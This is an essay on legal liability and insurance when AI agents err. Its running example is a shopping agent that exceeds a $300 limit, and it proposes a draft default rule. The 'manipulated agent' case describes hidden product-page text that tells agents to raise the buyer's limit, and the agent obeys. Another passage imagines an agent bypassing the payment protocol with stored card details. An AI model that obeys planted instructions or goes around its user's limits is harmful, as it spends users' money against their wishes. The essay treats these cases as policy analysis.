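Premiums can reflect safety quite well when losses are frequent. An insurer that covers a large deployer would soon see whether a new safeguard reduced misdirected payments.

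Rare losses are much harder to price. Suppose an insurer covers 500 certified deployers, each with a 0.05% yearly chance of a $20 million loss, and 500 uncertified ones with twice that chance. Over ten years, the insurer should expect about 2.5 large claims from the certified group and 5 from the uncertified group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and both groups will have changed their models many times by then.

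Insurers therefore have to rely partly on tests. Even if an agent passed all 5,835 tests, its true failure rate on similar tasks could plausibly be as high as one in 1,950. Real customers may also ask for things the tests did not include. Existing cybersecurity checks may not help much. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Her company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it fits the joinery firm's case, where the agent used valid credentials and nobody broke into its account.

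Prices also depend on who buys insurance. The Geneva Association's survey suggests that companies are more interested in coverage if they use generative AI extensively or have already had serious incidents. If insurers cannot identify the riskier buyers, higher prices may drive safer companies away, as in Hay and Spier's model. Compulsory insurance would prevent safer companies from dropping coverage but would not make prices more accurate.

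The losses are also correlated. Weil and colleagues point out that many applications could fail together if they depend on the same model. If 1,000 deployers each paid $20,000 a year for insurance, the insurer would collect $20 million a year. A faulty model update that caused a $20 million loss at just 50 of them would cost $1 billion, or 50 years of premiums.

### Insurers as supervisors

Supporters of AI insurance want insurers to act somewhat like private regulators. An insurer loses money when its customers' AI agents fail, sees claims from many companies and can change its conditions at each renewal. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC combines a safety standard, independent audits and insurance priced by how safe the system is. Weil and colleagues compare this approach to car insurance, where insurers offer discounts for safe driving.

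An insurer has these incentives only for the losses it covers. If it limits cover to $1 million, a 0.1% annual chance of a $20 million accident costs it an expected $1,000 a year. That is the same as the uninsured deployer's exposure, so the insurer would not offer a large enough discount to pay for the $5,000 precaution. An insurer may also exclude AI altogether, which is easier than learning to supervise it.

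A company that sells certificates for AI agents has a conflict of interest, because it earns more when more applicants pass. Losses on the related insurance would discourage it from passing unsafe agents only if it bore a meaningful share of those losses.

These weaknesses are a reason to give insurers a limited role. They can check spending limits, approval settings and records of common errors, and set premiums accordingly. For rare disasters, a regulator should set minimum precautions, since the deployer's assets and the insurer's coverage limit may both be too small to give either of them enough reason to invest in prevention. Weil and colleagues would also expand punitive damages to address uninsurable catastrophic risks.

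### When the named party cannot pay

A default that makes the deployer liable should also say who pays if the deployer cannot. For harm to strangers, a workable order would be:

1. The deployer must have a required amount in assets and insurance combined. A policy that excludes AI does not count, and the stranger can claim directly from the insurer.
2. If the deployer lacks that amount, a developer that charged for the model pays the shortfall. It can then seek recourse from the deployer.
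3. If there is no such developer, or it is also insolvent, a compensation fund pays the shortfall and pursues the deployer.

Suppose the required amount is $10 million. The table shows who would pay after the $1 million deployer's agent caused $20 million of harm.

| Situation | Deployer | Insurer | Developer | Fund | Loss left with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer has the required insurance | $1 million | $9 million | $0 | $0 | $10 million |
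| No insurance, and the developer charged for the model | $1 million | $0 | $9 million | $0 | $10 million |
| No insurance, and the deployer downloaded a free model | $1 million | $0 | $0 | $9 million | $10 million |

The developer can avoid this back-up liability by checking the deployer's insurance before giving the deployer access, and again at each renewal. The developer would still owe damages for its own fault. The insurer would have $9 million at stake, an expected cost of $9,000 a year, so it would gain from requiring the $5,000 precaution if it could verify compliance.

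Strangers would still bear half of this unusually large loss. A $20 million requirement would protect them fully, but it could shut small deployers out of the market if insurers refused to sell that much cover. A legislature could start with a lower requirement for agents that can do little damage and raise it as insurers gain experience.

This order should be mandatory when the harmed party is a stranger, who cannot check a deployer's finances, but it can be a default for customers. Two large companies could agree that nobody else will pay if the deployer cannot. A deployer selling to small firms would have to state its insurance limit beside its failure rate before capping its liability. The joinery firm could then see whether the deployer was able to keep its promise to repay a misdirected $20,000.

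## A worked case: the agent buys the wrong thing

A user asks a shopping agent for a desk chair and sets a limit of $300. The agent orders a $900 chair that the merchant makes to order and will not take back. The merchant delivers the chair as ordered. The user doesn't want it and could sell it secondhand for $500, so somebody has to bear a $400 loss.

The case is invented, but Wagman (2026) describes this kind of failure in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, calling it "authorized, delivered, and wrong". In Wagman's example, an agent plans a family vacation within a $5,000 budget and books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend.

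Existing law determines who bears such a loss, although Wagman writes that no rule does and no legislature has written one for agents. The user has already paid, so the user bears the loss unless they can cancel the sale, reverse the payment or recover from the deployer. Deployers' standard terms usually rule out recovery from the deployer, so most users would try the other two.

### Cancelling the sale

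Under the model Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, software can bind its user to an order. The law firm Proskauer considers a case in which a user asks an agent for running shoes under $100 and the agent buys a pair for £250. The firm concludes that the Act seems to make the user responsible, but sees room for other interpretations.

Section 10 of the Act contains an exception. In the version in Maine Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, an individual can cancel an automated transaction if all of these conditions hold:

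- The individual made an error while dealing with the other side's electronic agent, such as an automated checkout.
- That electronic agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
- On learning of the error, the individual promptly tells the other side about it and says that they did not intend to be bound.
- The individual takes reasonable steps to return what they received, or to destroy it if the other side asks.
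- The individual has not used it or benefited from it.

This right, which no contract can remove, fits a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website with no review page.

It is much less clear whether the section also covers a mistake by the user's own agent. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, think it does. In their example, a bot buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one, and the customer can reverse the purchase if the bot offered no way to prevent or correct the error. Future of Privacy Forum reads the section similarly. The Act gives this reading some support because it attributes a program's actions to its user, which would make the agent's error the user's error too.

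The wording of section 10 is harder to apply to the chair case. The electronic agent on the other side is the merchant's checkout, and the user never dealt with it personally. The drafters' official comment restricts the right to cases of human error and leaves a program's own mistakes to other law. Courts often give such comments weight, though they don't have to follow them. The checkout probably also showed a review page, which the agent clicked through. A court would then have to decide whether a chance to correct the order counts if only the agent saw it.

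The user would therefore probably lose under this part of section 10, although Stern and Greenwood call its practical effects largely untested. A shopper who misspeaks to a store's own assistant, and gets no chance to check the order, has a much better claim.

Another part of section 10 could become more useful as agents spread. If two parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, the party that followed it can cancel an order containing an error the procedure would have caught. Suppose the user and the merchant had agreed to a system in which merchants check orders against the buyer's spending limit. If the merchant skipped the check and accepted the $900 order, the user would have an argument for cancelling it. Both businesses and individuals can use this right, but a contract can remove it.

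The remaining possibility is the ordinary law of mistake. As Stern and Greenwood explain, a buyer who alone was mistaken can sometimes cancel a contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, seriously harmed the buyer, and was not a risk the buyer had taken on. The seller must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. In their example, an agent books a hotel in Paris, France, for a customer attending a conference in Paris, Texas. The hotel might have had reason to know of the mistake if the agent's booking note mentioned the Texas conference. Likewise, the chair merchant would have had reason to know if the $300 limit had arrived with the order, but not if it saw only an order for a chair.

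### Reversing the payment

Federal law protects consumers from unauthorized payments, but it uses different tests for credit cards and bank accounts. Regulation Z covers credit cards, and Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts.

| How the user paid | When the payment is unauthorized | What the user can lose if it is | Effect of giving the agent the card or login |
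|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Someone without actual, implied or apparent authority used the card, and the cardholder did not benefit | Up to $50 | The agent probably has at least apparent authority |
| Debit card or transfer from a consumer account | Someone else started the payment without actual authority, and the consumer did not benefit | $50 or $500 for a lost or stolen card, depending on how soon the user reports it, and possibly more if the user ignores a statement for over 60 days | Payments by whoever received the card or login generally count as authorized until the consumer tells the bank to stop them |
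| Transfer from a business account | The business did not authorize it, and the bank cannot rely on an agreed security procedure | Depends on the contract and the procedure | A payment that passes a reasonable security procedure usually binds the business |

The debit rule's exception for people who receive the card or login defeats the user's argument that the $900 payment was unauthorized because the agent had actual authority to spend only $300. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a consumer who lends a debit card to a relative is liable even if the relative spends more than the consumer allowed. A company that runs a shopping agent is in much the same position as the relative. If the agent runs on the user's own computer, a bank could argue that nobody other than the user started the payment.

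Credit cards give the user somewhat more ways to dispute the purchase. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that credit and debit cards provide different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. A credit card holder can dispute a charge for goods that the merchant did not deliver as agreed, and can sometimes raise a claim against the merchant with the card issuer. Card networks' rules also allow chargebacks, in which the cardholder's bank returns a disputed charge to the merchant. Typical grounds are fraud, non-delivery and goods that don't match their description. None of these grounds applies when the merchant sent the chair the agent ordered to the correct address.

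These rules were written when a person started nearly every payment, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions* points out. Financial services lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect court cases involving agents to test the rules.

### How banks and card companies have responded

In October and November 2026, several large American banks blocked agents or made customers responsible for them. By mid-October, four of the biggest were turning away agents that logged in with a customer's credentials, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). JPMorgan Chase also blocks agents from shopping with credit card details that customers give them (PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026)).

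송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, reports that Citi changed its online terms in November to treat whatever a customer's outside AI agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent. PNC and Citizens are also changing their rules, and Wells Fargo's change was due on November 24.

Citi's term adds little to existing law when an agent overspends, but it goes further when an agent is hacked. The customer did not give the login to a thief who steals it from the agent, and a consumer cannot waive rights under the statute behind Regulation E. A court might therefore refuse to apply the term to a theft from a consumer's account.

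The banks have a reasonable complaint, since they can see what an agent spends but not what the user asked for. Bank of America says its restrictions will stay while it develops protocols on who is liable, and it wants a human to approve money leaving an account (Albu 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). But banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. According to Albu, lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest.

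Card companies have more to gain from agents that shop. Mastercard wants agents to pay with tokens, which are substitute card numbers linked to the card the user chose (PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026)). A token could have its own spending limit, so a $900 charge on a token with a $300 limit would fail.

Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports that American Express is the only credit card provider that covers incorrect purchases by AI. The company is also building a system that checks each purchase against the customer's preferences and limits before the agent pays (Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026)). Covering errors gives it a reason to catch them. American Express also usually issues the card and runs the network, so it deals with both the cardholder and the merchant.

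The agents' suppliers have so far relied mainly on asking the user to approve purchases. OpenAI kept its approval step when it extended ChatGPT Wallet to more American Express cardholders in December (Apetrei, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*). Wagman expects this safeguard to disappear and thinks it should, because an agent that needs approval for each purchase is only "a faster checkout button".

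There is no agreement about who should pay when an agent buys the wrong thing. At a banking conference in November, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reports. Wagman suggests looking for the least-cost avoider, with the card industry's move to chip cards as a model. Under that "liability shift", the party that had not adopted chip technology bore certain losses from counterfeit cards. Wagman doubts that companies will agree on a similar rule for agents by themselves, since each would prefer that someone else bear the loss.

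### What the Agent Payments Protocol records

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a shared technical standard for proving what a user allowed an agent to buy. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of the agent's authority. When the user will not be present for the purchase, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and its accompanying guide set out roughly these steps:

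1. The agent repeats the task back to the user and drafts two "open" mandates, one with conditions for the order and one with conditions for the payment.
2. The user approves both on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code controls instead of a language model.
3. The agent finds a product, and the merchant signs the proposed order.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that specific order and presents them with the open ones.
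5. The merchant checks the order against the user's conditions. The company that supplies the payment credential, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment in the same way.
6. Each accepts or rejects the mandate it received, and signed receipts record the results.

The checks in the fifth step must also run in ordinary code, so that a persuasive product description cannot override a spending limit. If the user's mandate contains a $300 limit, the $900 order should fail.

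The agent could still buy the chair in several ways. It might have written a $1,000 limit into the draft mandate, and the user might have approved the draft without noticing the limit. The merchant and the wallet company might have skipped their checks. Or the agent might have bypassed the protocol and used card details stored in the user's browser. The mandates and receipts would help a court distinguish these explanations, which suggest that different parties are responsible.

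AP2 doesn't determine who pays in any of them. Its stated aim is to provide evidence that helps payment networks establish accountability. The specification leaves open how the agent turns the user's words into conditions, how long companies must keep the records, and how a dispute process should use them. Wagman adds that a signature can prove what the user authorized but not that the agent understood what the user wanted.

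Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives an example of the evidence problem that arises without such mandates. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the agent company's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment company's records show a charge. All three records may be accurate, but none of them connects the charge to the task. The agent may have used a permission the user gave weeks earlier, and the retailer would have had no reason to question it.

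The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the U.S. Senate on July 21, 2026, would require some authorized agents to keep real-time records of what they do. Fortune notes that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence linking those records to the merchant's and the payment company's.

### When asking the user is worth it

A confirmation prompt would have prevented the chair purchase if the user had read it. But confirming takes time, and most orders are correct. Asking for confirmation is worthwhile only if *q* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *q* is the chance that the order is wrong, *r* is the share of errors the user catches, *L* is the loss from a wrong order, and *c* is the cost of confirming.

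Suppose one order in 500 is wrong, confirming takes 5 cents' worth of the user's time, and users catch 80% of errors. The break-even loss is:

$0.05 ÷ (0.002 × 0.8) = $31.25

Whether a confirmation is worthwhile depends on how much the user could lose, not on the price. If the $900 chair could be sent back for a $15 fee, a confirmation would save an average of 2.4 cents, which is less than it costs. For a $40 nonrefundable ticket, it would save an average of 6.4 cents. In this case the user stands to lose $400 on the chair, so asking would save an average of 64 cents, even if nobody knew that the chair was over the limit.

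All these figures are hypothetical, and the break-even point changes a good deal with them.

| Change in the assumptions | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| None | $31 |
| Users catch only half of the errors | $50 |
| Only one order in 2,000 is wrong | $125 |
| Waiting for the user costs another $1.50 on average, because tickets may sell out | $969 |
| The order breaks a recorded limit, and nine in ten such orders are wrong | 7 cents |

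The last row matters most for the chair. An agent shouldn't ask about every purchase, but when it is about to spend three times the user's limit, asking is almost always worth 5 cents. The row above it shows why some users will want to approve a purchase in advance. Someone who wants two concert tickets the moment they go on sale may lose them if they have to wake up and confirm.

### Why not cancel every unconfirmed purchase?

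A legislature could extend section 10 to agents by letting users cancel any purchase they had not personally confirmed. This would solve the user's problem in the chair case and be easy for courts to apply. But merchants would respond by requiring users to confirm every purchase.

Suppose an agent places 1,000 orders with the same error rate as before. A mistake would cost $10 on each of 900 orders and $200 on each of the other 100.

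| Which orders the user confirms | Time | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $58 | $58.00 |
| All | $50 | $11.60 | $61.60 |
| All, but users get careless and catch only half of the errors | $50 | $29 | $79.00 |
| Only those where a mistake would cost $200 | $5 | $26 | $31.00 |

Confirming everything is slightly worse than confirming nothing, and much worse once users begin to click without reading.

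People whose agents had made no mistake would also use the right to cancel. Some might cancel a ticket because the price had fallen. Two of the 1,000 orders are wrong, but if 30 other users changed their minds, there would be 32 cancellations. A merchant that lost $400 on each returned made-to-order chair would then lose $12,800, only $800 of it because of agents' errors. European Union law gives consumers 14 days to cancel most online purchases for any reason, but it makes exceptions for personalized goods and for tickets to events on a fixed date, presumably because those cancellations are expensive for sellers.

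Such a rule would also put the loss on the wrong party. A merchant may not know that an agent placed the order, and it can't see a limit that nobody sent it. The deployer could have enforced the $300 limit with a simple check in ordinary code, but this rule would not hold it liable for failing to do so.

### A draft default

A better rule would let the user undo a purchase only if the agent should have asked and did not. It would make the deployer refund the user first, and then move the cost to a merchant or payment company that had ignored the limit. In plain words, it could read as follows:

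1. Before an agent buys anything without asking, the deployer must show the user a short list of limits and get the user's approval. The list must include the highest total price and whether the agent may buy things that the user can't return.
2. The agent must ask the user before placing an order that breaks a limit. It must also ask if a mistake could cost the user more than $50 after any refund.
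3. If the agent should have asked and did not, the user may reject the purchase. The user must tell the deployer within 14 days of learning of it and hand over the item unused. The deployer must then refund the full price within ten business days, and may keep or resell the item.
4. If the agent asked, and the screen correctly showed the item, total price, refund terms and any broken limit, a user who confirmed bears the loss. The user also bears the loss from an order that was within the limits and did not require a question.
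5. A merchant or payment company that received a limit and accepted an order that broke it must reimburse the deployer for its loss. If both did so, each pays half. A merchant that did not receive the limit keeps the sale.
6. If a thief uses the user's card or login, the payment company must apply the ordinary rules on unauthorized payments. Giving a login to an agent does not authorize a thief to use it.
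7. The deployer must keep a record of the limits, questions and answers. If the record is missing and the deployer could have kept it, a court will presume that the agent should have asked and did not.

The $50 in the second rule is the break-even loss if users catch half the errors. A regulator would need to replace it with a figure based on measured error rates and adjust that figure as agents change.

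The deployer pays first because the user can easily identify it and because it is usually the least-cost avoider of this kind of error. The user doesn't have to find out whether the merchant or the wallet company skipped a check. The rule also includes a mild penalty default, since a deployer that fails to record the user's limits will usually lose any dispute about them.

The draft gives deployers little reason to ask users about every order just to shift losses to them. Users already bear small losses on orders within their limits, so asking about a $10 pair of socks saves the deployer nothing and annoys its customers.

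#### Permitted opt-outs

Users can change their limits at any time. They can also let the agent skip the $50 question for a named task, such as buying two concert tickets this week for up to $1,000 in total. The agent must show the new limit on the approval screen, and a line in the deployer's terms of service is not enough.

A consumer should not be able to give up the refund for an order that breaks a recorded limit, at least for the first $5,000. The deployer can prevent nearly all such orders cheaply, and few people who set a $300 limit would knowingly agree to pay for a $900 chair. A small business could give up this refund under the same conditions that apply when the joinery firm gives up cover for misdirected payments. The draft also preserves the individual's existing rights under section 10.

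The companies can change how they divide the loss among themselves by ordinary contract. A merchant can refuse agents or require the user to confirm any order, which AP2 already allows. A chair maker that never accepts returns would probably do so.

### Testing the draft

#### An honest error

The user approved a limit of $300, but the agent misread the price of a $900 chair and bought it with a stored card. The user rejects the chair and gets the $900 back. The deployer sells the chair for $500 and bears the $400 loss, because the merchant never received the limit. If the purchase had gone through AP2, and the merchant and the wallet company had both received the limit but failed to apply it, each would owe the deployer $200.

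This gives the deployer a reason to send the limit to the other companies. A merchant might avoid liability by refusing to receive limits, but deployers could then send their customers' orders elsewhere. If too few merchants took part, a legislature could copy the chip-card rule and make merchants that invite agents but can't read a limit bear the loss. It shouldn't apply that rule to merchants that never agreed to deal with agents.

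#### A vague instruction

Suppose the user had asked for "dining chairs, up to $300", and the agent bought three nonrefundable chairs for $300 each. The user meant $300 in total, but the agent's reading was not absurd.

Under the draft, a court would rarely need to decide what the user meant, because the agent had to turn the instruction into a total price and get the user's approval. If the approved list stated a total of $300, the agent broke the limit and the deployer pays. If the screen clearly showed three non-returnable chairs for $900 and the user approved them, the user bears the loss. If the deployer never showed a list, it pays because it didn't confirm what the user meant.

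The draft gives the user less protection when the agent buys something the user merely dislikes. If the agent buys a $290 chair that the user finds ugly and can return for $15, the user pays the $15. If the refund covered every disappointing purchase, the deployer would be insuring the user's preferences, and other users would pay for it through higher fees.

#### A manipulated agent

A product page contains hidden text instructing shopping agents to treat the buyer's limit as $1,000. The agent follows the instruction and buys the $900 chair. The user had not approved the new limit, so the deployer refunds the user. If the merchant planted the text, the deployer can pursue the merchant for fraud. If an outsider planted it and disappeared, the deployer bears the loss, which is reasonable because it chose to let text on a web page affect a spending limit.

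The result is different if a criminal steals the user's card details from the agent and buys a chair for themselves. The agent did not place that order, so the payment company treats it as an unauthorized payment. If the deployer's poor security caused the theft, the payment company could seek to recover its loss from the deployer under ordinary negligence law. Letting payment companies avoid this duty with terms like Citi's would weaken the draft, so consumer contracts should not be able to override the sixth rule.

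#### A dishonest user

A user who wanted the $900 chair and confirmed the order might later regret it and claim that the agent had acted alone. The claim fails because the deployer can produce the signed confirmation. If the user had typed "go ahead, spend more" in a conversation, the agent should still have shown the new limit on the approval screen. That step protects the deployer if the user later denies sending the message, and the user if somebody else sent it.

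A more careful cheat could set a $300 limit and try to trick their own agent into breaking it. They would gain little, because they would have to return the chair unused to get their $900 back. Concert tickets are riskier for the deployer, since a user could attend the concert and reject the purchase the next morning. The draft should treat a used ticket like a used chair, and require users who know about a purchase with a fixed date to reject it before that date. A deployer could also ask a user with several rejected purchases to confirm every order, which would cost an honest user 5 cents each time.
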